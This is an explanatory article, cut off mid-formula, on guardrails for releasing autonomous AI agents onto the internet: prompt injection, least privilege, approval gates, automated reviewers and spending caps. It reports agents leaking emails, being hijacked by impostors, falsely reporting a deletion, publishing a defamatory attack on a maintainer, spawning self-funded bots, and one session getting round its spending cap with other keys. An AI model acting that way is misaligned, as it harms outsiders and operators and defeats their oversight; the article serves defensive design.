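# Guardrails for releasing autonomous AI agents onto the open internet

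## What it means to release an autonomous agent onto the open internet

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that turns the model's output into actions such as opening a web page, running code, sending an email or paying a bill. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and holds its accounts. Releasing an agent onto the open internet means letting its actions reach websites, services and people outside the operator's own systems, often with nobody watching each step. Guardrails are the limits and checks that people place around an agent, as distinct from the values or habits its developer trained into the model.

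Suppose a small firm tells an agent to research the heat pump market, buy whatever data it needs and publish a report. Even this ordinary, well-meant task involves reading strangers' web pages, spending money and publishing claims under somebody's name.

### How the loop works

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt containing the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the task. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for a named action with specified inputs. If it produces a tool call, the software carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a final message.

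For the heat-pump agent, the first call might be a web search. The results are added to the prompt as text, the model picks a page to open, and that page's text is added too. Dozens of calls later, the agent pays for a sales dataset, runs a script to chart it and posts the finished report. The whole sequence is the agent's trajectory. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. Bolin calls this compaction. A condition that the operator mentioned once, early on, may then remain only as part of a summary.

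Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and sites it can access). A weakness in any one can undermine safeguards in the others. Most operators rent the model from a developer and have little control over its training, but they largely control the other three parts.

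### Who is in control

Systems vary a lot in how much the model decides. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into five levels by what the model controls. The last column below applies this scale to the heat-pump task.

| Level | What the model does | Who is in control | In the heat-pump task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on program flow | The human | Drafts a paragraph, which the program prints |
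| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | The human decides how functions work, the system when they run | Sends a question to the pricing branch or the regulation branch |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and its inputs | The human decides what functions run, the system how | Picks the search tool and writes the query |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and whether to go on | The human decides what functions exist, the system which to use, when and how | Searches again, buys data or finishes |
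| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system | Writes and runs its own program to collect prices |

The last step is the important one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open gaps that no developer foresaw, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build such agents.

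The table in the paper would put an ordinary coding assistant at the top level of the paper's autonomy scale, because it writes and runs code. The text limits that level to agents whose code runs "beyond predefined constraints". This excludes a coding agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions from reaching outside systems. For someone deciding about a release, human oversight matters more than whether the agent writes code, since a firm can watch a code-writing agent closely and leave a much simpler one alone with a credit card for a month. Here, an agent is fully autonomous when no human is able or expected to approve, correct or stop it in the normal course.

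### From AutoGPT to agents with wallets

Agents of this kind reached a wide public in March 2023, when the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with a web browser and files. It got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the early agents as generally fragile, since one badly formed action or failed tool call could derail a whole run. Later systems gave the model a lasting workspace, with files, a terminal, a browser, logs and reusable procedures, so it could resume work and recover from mistakes. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own machine, receives instructions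 through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and had 247,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by early March 2026. In February 2026 a developer using the pseudonym Sigil announced Automaton, an agent intended to pay for its own computer with no human operator. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reported an early objection by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

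### What the open internet adds

A company can run the same loop inside its own network, on documents its staff wrote, with accounts that can't reach anything outside. On the open internet, strangers write most of what the agent reads, and some of them want to steer it. They can try to do this through prompt injection, which is text in a page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI system to recommend that supplier.

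Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Engineers fixed SQL injection by marking the input as data, so that the database never executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why that fix does not work for prompt injection. A language model receives data and instructions as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, or put markers around outside text. Both help, but neither creates a boundary that the model is bound to respect, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will.

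In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the public archive Common Crawl for nearly 4,000 known phrasings of these traps, then checked the matches for context. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about the attack. Google's security team had the same problem in its own scan of the web, where many matches came from research papers. A search for known phrasings misses attacks in new wording, so the true number is probably higher.

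Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Together, the two findings imply that an agent reading pages at random would follow an injection roughly once in 1.5 million pages, even at the highest compliance rate.

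But agents do not read pages at random. An agent searching for heat-pump prices will find pages whose owners have a stake in the answer. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed four in five of the injections. Many of these were defensive, meant to protect content or detect bots, but about 1,500 across the full dataset were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. One template, used on 540 pages of a single site, described the page as the authoritative source on its topic and instructed the model to trust no other. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of the page that browsers never display, so a person checking the agent's sources by eye would miss them. The models in the trials also only had to summarise. A slanted summary is a nuisance, but an agent with a payment card and a publishing account can turn the same mistake into a purchase or a public claim.

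An agent on the open internet can also affect people who never agreed to deal with it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then wrote and published an attack on him, which he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The developer Simon Willison judged that the agent was running on OpenClaw (Willison, 2026). At first Shambaugh could not tell whose agent it was. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described a setup with minimal supervision, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a later post. Having an agent ask its operator's permission before risky steps protects the operator, but it protects people like Shambaugh only if the operator is paying attention and cares about them.

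An agent may also be able to spend money. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists among its hazards that an agent working in its operator's browser may inherit every account the operator left logged in. An agent with its own funds can also rent computers. *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026), an issue of the newsletter The Innermost Loop, reported that an OpenClaw agent had rented a server with Bitcoin, started a second bot on it and used its own cryptocurrency wallet to pay for that bot's access to a model, with no person approving the purchase. Once an agent can do this, switching off the machine it started on may not end the run.

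Finally, many online actions cannot be undone. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, attributes earlier incidents to agents having tools for irreversible actions, such as sending email, executing code and changing databases. A cryptocurrency transfer is the clearest example, because the loss is immediate and final. The heat-pump firm might get a refund on a bad dataset, but if its report wrongly calls a competitor's product dangerous, readers will have copied and shared the claim before anyone takes it down.

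### Three kinds of release

Who stands behind an agent decides which guardrails can work at all.

Most often, the agent acts for a known user, as the heat-pump agent does. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that websites should be open to such agents, provided that they stay within what the user delegated, carry credentials that others can check, and owe the user a duty of loyalty. A known user can set limits and answer for the results, but may not know what the agent is doing. Jack Luo, a computer science student, connected his OpenClaw agent to some platforms made for agents and later found that it had set up a dating profile for him and was screening matches.

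When a laboratory trains or tests an agent, a responsible organisation exists and its staff can stop the run, but they are still finding out how the model behaves. If they give it live access, outside sites become part of an experiment without their operators' consent. The testing incidents of 2026 arose in this setting. Academic projects can raise the same issue. *OpenLife* (2026) ran persistent agents on live platforms, where they kept diaries to carry their memory from one session to the next and changed their publishing strategy when the first one failed. One agent exposed a scam marketplace for gig work and the others got the warning, which was a good outcome, though nobody had assigned the task.

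The hardest case is the self-funding agent with no one in charge. It holds money and pays for its own computing, so it can outlast its operator's interest in it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, break the road to that point into four levels, and the useful thing to ask at each is who can still shut the agent down:

- At level 1 a sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing. Ending the process or revoking the credentials ends the agent.
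- At level 2 the agent covers its own costs. In symbols, E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends in that period on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The hosting company can still switch it off, however full its wallet.
- At level 3 the agent starts copies of itself on other machines. It persists if new copies appear faster than outsiders remove them.
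- At level 4 it also rewrites its own strategies and code when platforms act against it, and no single party can reliably stop it.

No agent had reached level 4 when Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They still expect such agents before long because the separate pieces (wallets, rentable servers, paid online work, automatic updates) already exist. The levels also help make loose descriptions more precise. For example, an agent with a wallet and one rented server has no sponsor, but it still depends on whoever rents it the server.

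### Hard and soft limits

The heat-pump firm does not want its agent to spend more than $500. It can write that in the instructions or give the agent a prepaid card with $500 on it. The written instruction is a soft limit, which holds only as long as the model follows it. The card is a hard limit, which software or an institution outside the model enforces regardless of what the model decides.

Soft limits share the prompt with everything else the agent reads, so an injected sentence competes with them directly. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes get through, and to rely on safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than an outside party while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, an agent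 could not use the company card while reading a stranger's web page.

Hard limits fail differently, because they cover only what somebody thought to cover. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, also has a sandbox, but it is off by default. Hard limits also can't judge quality. An agent can use the prepaid card to buy a worthless dataset as easily as a good one, up to $500, and only the model's judgement or a person's can prevent it. Operators therefore need soft limits as well, but should not rely on them to protect anything they could not bear to lose.

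An operator meets the guardrails in roughly this order:

1. Permissions and approval gates: which tools the agent gets, and which actions wait until a person allows them. The heat-pump agent might browse freely but need a yes before it publishes.
2. Spending limits, on purchases and on the computing that the agent itself uses up.
3. Identification, so that a data seller can find out whose agent is buying. One method is a delegation credential, a signed record of who authorised the agent, for what and until when.
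4. Testing, first in a sandbox and then through deployment checkpoints, stages at which the agent must meet set conditions before it gets wider access.
5. Third-party verification, in which someone other than the developer or operator checks who the agent is or how it behaves.
6. Monitoring of the trajectory while the agent runs, with a way to stop it and to repair what it has done.
7. Legal responsibility, which settles who pays when the report libels a competitor and the other six have not prevented it.

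## Setting permissions and deciding which actions need human approval

Before starting its agent, the heat-pump firm has to decide what the agent can reach and when it must wait for a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat these as separate decisions. They use "agency" for an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools, and "autonomy" for the extent to which its designers let it work without the user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unwatched all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. It makes sense to settle agency first, because nobody has to supervise a tool the agent doesn't have.

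### Removing what the task does not need

The firm first writes down the task, which is to publish one report on the company blog about domestic heat-pump prices, using public web pages and purchased sales data. It then writes down that the agent should not contact suppliers, open new accounts, make safety claims about named competitors or change any other page of the site.

Agents often overreach while trying to help, so the second list matters, though it is easy to skip. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log for Claude Code, its coding agent. In two of them, nobody was attacking the agent. One user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job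 with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

The firm next lists the tools and accounts the agent needs for this report, which are a search tool, a page reader, somewhere to run scripts, a way to pay for data and access to the blog. It removes everything else. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means a program gets only the access its job requires. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies the principle to agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines running a company's software. It recommends setting access for each task, not for each agent product. The heat-pump agent should therefore lose its access once the report is out, even if the firm uses the same software next week to answer customer emails.

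The firm can also limit access within each account. A blog login may allow drafting without publishing, and the scripts that draw charts need no internet connection. The agent doesn't need to see any passwords either. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tools hold the credentials and log in for the agent, so the agent never reads them and can't leak them.

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Serious harm typically requires a single session to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to send information out or change something. Podala Narasimha draws on this observation by Simon Willison, which Meta formalised as its "Agents Rule of Two". The heat-pump agent seems to need all three, because it reads strangers' pages, holds a card and publishes. But the firm can divide the work between two agents. The first reads the web, has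 no card or blog access, and passes a summary to the second. The second can buy data and write drafts but never opens a web page. A planted instruction could still distort the summary, so the split limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a good report.

For each action that remains, the firm asks whether it can undo the action and who would be harmed if it went wrong. A wrong figure in a draft takes a few minutes to fix. A useless dataset costs the firm some money. A false claim about a competitor is hard to retract and harms someone who had no say in it. The firm should replace irreversible actions with reversible ones where it can, for example by having the agent save a draft instead of posting. A person needs to approve any irreversible action that the firm cannot replace and any action that could harm outsiders.

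### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy by the role that the user plays. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, the tools and the computer the same throughout, along with the request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's part changes:

- As an operator, the user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search terms or completes code when the user wants help. (Here the word has a narrower sense than usual.)
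- As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent. The agent might summarise reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but has no direct way to take over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent.
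- As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

The heat-pump firm could act as a consultant on the plan and as an approver for purchases and publication. Feng and colleagues also propose that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run.

Some evidence suggests that autonomy is separate from capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product's design mattered as well as the model.

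Autonomy isn't completely separate from capability, though, because an agent that consults its user must be able to recognise when it needs advice. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If it can't, a firm that relies on the agent to ask may end up giving it far more autonomy than intended.

### What agents do when the decision to ask is theirs

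For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory environment. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could rewrite their own instructions and run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to break them.

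One agent disabled its own email to protect a secret told to it by a researcher who was not its operator. The agent asked for confirmation first, but it asked the researcher, who wanted the message deleted, rather than its operator. She said yes twice, and the operator had to set up the email again. The agent reported that it had deleted the secret, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

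Other failures exposed private information. One agent gave an unauthorized person a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine of them. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but handed over the whole email containing it, along with bank and medical details. Agents also wasted resources. Two exchanged messages for at least nine days after a researcher set them talking. Others kept ever-longer records of their conversations, which, together with some large attachments, caused the mail server to stop working.

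In the worst cases, an outsider took control. Someone posing as the operator got an agent to erase its memory files and reassign administrative access. Another researcher got an agent to remove people from a chat server. In a test after the two weeks, an agent sent a fabricated accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, and another would not alter stored messages despite repeated attempts to persuade it. When one agent noticed a suspicious pattern in a researcher's requests, it warned a second agent, and the two agreed to be more careful. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not try to measure how often. They also used an early version of the software, so the study does not provide a failure rate for today's agents.

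Shapira and colleagues argue that the failures happened partly because the agents had no reliable way to keep track of whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to start, so long unattended runs were not the main problem. Narrower access would have prevented some of the damage, since an agent without administrator rights, and with instructions it could not edit, would have been much harder to take over. But an email assistant has to read and send email, so removing tools would not have stopped the leaks. For actions like these, software outside the model has to decide when to ask for approval, and has to ask the right person.

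### How an approval gate works

Podala Narasimha places the approval gate in a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the heat-pump agent calls the publishing tool, the gateway suspends the call and contacts the approver. The request shows who asked for the action, the reason, the exact arguments (the inputs to the tool) and a preview of what would change, which here is the full text of the report and the page where it would appear. If the approver saw only "Publish report?", they would have to trust the agent's account of its own work, which the email incident shows to be risky.

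Each approval applies to only one call. The gateway computes a hash, a short code derived from the tool's name and the arguments. If the agent changes one figure after approval, the new call produces a different hash and the gateway blocks it. Approvals also expire, so the agent cannot use one days later. Two identical purchases would have the same hash, so the gateway should also cancel each approval once the agent has used it. If nobody responds to an approval request, the action should not go ahead.

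Podala Narasimha sorts actions into four tiers to decide which calls need a gate. The table shows his rules for live systems and how they might apply to the heat-pump agent.

| Tier | Rule on a live system | Heat-pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Runs automatically | Searches, opens pages, reads purchased data |
| Propose | Runs automatically, and a person reviews the result | Drafts the report, prepares an order without paying |
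| Act | Waits for approval | Pays for data, publishes the report |
| Destructive | Blocked | Deletes blog posts or customer files |

The rules are looser on a development system, where only deletion needs approval. The gateway checks a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, because both affect how risky the call is. For example, changing the number of copies of a program that a cluster runs is routine, but changing it to zero shuts the program down. The firm could similarly make its gateway reject any draft that names a competitor.

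The tiers need some adjustment for the open internet. Podala Narasimha wrote them for systems where a company can reverse most changes and deletion is the main danger. The heat-pump firm can restore a deleted blog post from a backup, but it can't take back a false claim that thousands of people have read. Publication therefore deserves at least as much care as deletion. Podala Narasimha presents the architecture as a design and reports no measurements of how well it works, so the firm should test its own gate before relying on it, using dummy accounts:

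1. Try to publish without approval.
2. Approve a draft, change one figure and try to publish the new version.
3. Use the same approval twice, then try one that has expired.
4. Send the approval from somebody else's account.
5. Try to get the same result another way, such as a script that contacts the blog directly. Podala Narasimha adds a second check inside the system that the agent wants to change, so the rule holds even if the agent gets around the gateway with a stolen credential.
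6. Slip one clearly harmful request in among a normal day's requests, and see whether the approver notices.

The first five attempts should all fail. The sixth tests the approver, and people do badly at it.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally required its users' approval before it ran commands or changed files. In an early count, Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But people who see dozens of harmless requests a day can stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

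Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own files, and people may do better with real stakes. Still, the drop is consistent with fatigue, and a firm shouldn't assume its own staff are immune.

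Many users avoid approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Earlier in the year, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that regulators should not require approval for every action. That may be right for programming, where people can test the code and undo most mistakes. The argument is weaker for the heat-pump report, because readers may see a false claim on the blog before anyone interrupts the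 agent.

### Fewer gates, or automated review

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to request approval less often and for more consequential actions. Anthropic had a model classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and the model labeled only 0.8% as irreversible. If an operator required approval only for those, a run of 250 actions would produce about two requests on average. About half the calls came from software engineering, so an agent that publishes or buys things will probably need more approvals, but one run should not produce hundreds of requests.

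People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users approved nearly every individual command but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Some rejections were surely about taste and not safety, but a plan shows where the work is heading, which a person can judge more easily than a line of code. The heat-pump firm might therefore review the plan at the start and the report at the end, and have the agent request approval for each purchase separately.

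The other response is to have software review the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026. Safe actions, such as reading files, run immediately, while a second model checks riskier ones first. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action, and text planted in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

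In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

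An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This shows little about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without it. The firm's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. OpenAI's own automated review reduced the success rate of attacks from 19% with full access to about 6%, which would still be a serious problem for an agent with a payment card.

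Automated reviewers make mistakes too. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a code submission has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reads every request carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The reviewer is also a language model, so it isn't the model-free safeguard David C recommends. The heat-pump firm can let it screen the hundreds of small steps, while a person approves the purchases and the report.

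### When the harm falls on outsiders

All of these gates depend on an operator who would refuse a harmful action. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on the matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh without anyone checking it first. The agent had taken on a task that Shambaugh had prepared for beginners to learn from. The attack came after he closed the agent's request under matplotlib's own approval rule, which requires a human in the loop who can show that they understand any new code.

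Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

The agent's operator later called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent had scheduled tasks for finding projects and submitting code unattended. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, a sensible way to protect the operator's files and passwords. The operator also switched between models from different companies so that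 no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Neither the isolation nor the switching protected the people the agent wrote about.

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh considered two explanations. Either a person had told the agent to retaliate, or the behaviour had grown out of its personality file, which an OpenClaw agent can edit itself. He thought the danger was much the same either way, but the difference matters for an approval gate. A gate on publishing would have shown the post to the operator first, and he might have stopped it if the attack was the agent's idea, but he would have approved it if he wanted the attack himself.

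People who run websites can set rules for agents only on their own sites. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote and edited encyclopedia entries until Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned it. The agent then published several posts complaining about the editors on its blog, which they had no control over.

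## Spending limits

The heat-pump firm's agent now waits for a person's approval before it buys a dataset. But even when the agent buys nothing, the firm pays for each model call and each hour on a rented server. Nobody could approve those charges one by one, so the firm needs automatic spending limits.

In May 2026 an agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about 24 hours. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) recounts that its operator wanted an index of DN42, a hobby network where people practise the routing methods used on the internet's backbone. The operator gave the agent a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the key gave full access and that the agent rented five servers with 48 processors each. The agent then ran its setup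 template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. People who followed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

### Kinds of limit

An operator can cap spending in several ways, and each leaves something open.

| Limit | Heat-pump example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | $200 for any one dataset | The agent buys twenty datasets |
| Per period | $100 a day | The agent runs for months |
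| Per task | $500 for this report | The agent starts further tasks, each with its own budget |
| Total | $2,000 over the agent's lifetime | One bad purchase uses up most of it |
| By merchant | Three named data sellers only | The agent overspends at those three |
| By expiry date | No payments after Friday | The agent spends everything on Thursday |
| Prepaid balance | A card with $500 on it | A supplier bills the firm later for more |

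A merchant limit, which restricts the agent to a list of approved sellers, is the most useful spending limit against prompt injection because it is the only one that controls where the money goes. If a planted instruction sends the agent to a fake data shop, a $200 cap still lets the shop take up to $200, while a merchant limit blocks the payment.

A prepaid balance is usually the safest choice for purchases, but it may not limit cloud spending, because cloud providers commonly charge after the customer has used the service. If the DN42 operator had registered a card with $500 on it, the bank could have declined the charge and the operator would still have owed AWS the money. The firm therefore needs separate limits for purchases and for computing.

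### Where to enforce a limit

The weakest place is the prompt, where a spending cap is only a soft limit.

A spending limit can also be set in the agent's own code, meaning the program that runs the loop. Vaughan (2026), in *The 272K Tripwire*, describes a Codex setting that caps a session's reasoning at 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers charge. Code like this can count every call as it happens, so it reacts quickly, but it covers only the calls that go through it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes a session that reached its limit, wrote its own program to call models through separately billed keys, and cost $453 in a day. An operator who sets a cap should first remove every other key and card the agent could use.

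A wallet is software that holds the keys to digital money. The operator can limit spending by keeping a small balance in the wallet, or by using a wallet service that won't sign payments above a set amount. The second option works only if the service keeps the signing key, because an agent that can read the key can sign payments of any size up to the balance.

The bank that issued a payment card can decline an agent's charge based on its amount, merchant or date, regardless of which program the agent used to make it.

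Cloud and model providers can refuse to supply an expensive service at all. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account-wide rules that block expensive types of server. A firm would give each agent its own account so that the rules don't affect the firm's other work. Similar rules can restrict which models a key gives access to. In another case Schmidt described, attackers stole keys from a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, and ran up $14,000 in one day on Claude models. The agency had built a chatbot on Haiku, one of the cheaper Claude models, but its keys worked for all of them.

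### Why an alert is not a limit

A spending alert notifies the operator after spending passes a set amount, while a spending limit blocks the next charge. The two are easy to confuse on a settings page because both appear as a box containing a dollar amount.

AWS's budget tool can send email or take automatic action, but it relies on billing figures that run up to 24 hours behind, so either response can come a day late. InfoQ reported that the victims in both AWS cases learned of the problem from their credit cards.

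Even a prompt alert helps only if someone reads it. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that attackers stole an API key in March from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. They used $600,000 worth of model credits, and nobody noticed for weeks.

Monitoring an agent's actions reveals overspending much sooner than monitoring its costs. AWS's activity log records a new server or a model call within minutes, but its cost may take a day to appear. An operator can set an alarm on that log and connect it to a program that shuts the servers down, so that the alarm acts as a spending limit with a delay of a few minutes.

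### How much can get past a cap

The delay matters because the agent keeps spending until the limit takes effect. The worst-case loss is

L = C + r × d

where C is the cap, r is the rate of spending after the agent reaches it, and d is the metering delay, the time from crossing the cap until the charges stop.

The DN42 agent spent $6,531 in 24 hours, or about $272 an hour. With instant metering, a $50 cap would have stopped it after 11 minutes. If the spending figures had arrived eight hours late, the servers would have run for another eight hours after the first $50, adding $2,177, and the loss could have reached about $2,227. With the full 24-hour lag, the same calculation gives $6,581, slightly more than the agent actually spent, so the cap would have had no effect.

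Other reported cases were much faster. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day on stolen model access. Agents can also run up large charges quickly without any theft. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, covered a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an agent ran up a $50,000 bill. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, the agent was reconciling a financial company's accounts when it met a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix it, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour.

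The table applies a $50 cap to all four cases, using average rates.

| Case | Spending per hour | Time to spend $50 | Worst loss, 5-minute delay | Worst loss, 1-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $272 | 11 minutes | $73 | $322 |
| Small agency's stolen keys | $583 | 5 minutes | $99 | $633 |
| Stolen access, $100,000 a day | $4,167 | 43 seconds | $397 | $4,217 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | 4 seconds | $4,217 | $50,050 |

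When an agent spends this quickly, the cap matters much less than the delay in stopping the charges. Lowering the cap from $50 to $10 would save the DN42 operator $40, while cutting the delay from eight hours to five minutes would save more than $2,100. A firm that knows the largest loss it can afford (L) can calculate the longest acceptable delay as (L − C) / r, where C is the cap and r is the rate of spending. At the DN42 rate, an operator with a $50 cap who can afford to lose $100 has 11 minutes to stop the charges after reaching the cap.

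The operator can also reduce r, as the rule against large servers does. For r, the operator should use the highest rate the agent could reach. The DN42 agent kept duplicating its servers, so it was probably spending well above $272 an hour by the end.

The delay has to include all the time until the charges stop. If the alert arrives at midnight and the operator wakes at seven, those seven hours count. Closing the agent's program may not stop the charges, because any servers the agent rented keep running and adding charges until somebody turns them off.

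### Reserving money before each action

The formula assumes steady spending. A single order for a $6,000 data subscription immediately exceeds a $500 cap, and fast metering afterwards doesn't help. To prevent this, software has to check each action before it happens. Churchill recommends a check that stops the agent and messages a person if the next call would exceed the limit.

A simple check can still fail when an agent runs several tasks at once. Suppose the heat-pump agent has spent $400 of its $500, and two of its tasks each find an $80 dataset at the same moment. Both check the balance while $100 is left, and both buy, which brings the total to $560. In general, if n tasks check at the same time and each then spends up to m, they can overshoot the cap by up to (n − 1) × m.

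The cure is to reserve the money first. A ledger outside the agent keeps two totals, the money already spent (S) and the money on hold (H). When a task wants to do something that could cost up to m, the ledger allows it only if

S + H + m ≤ C

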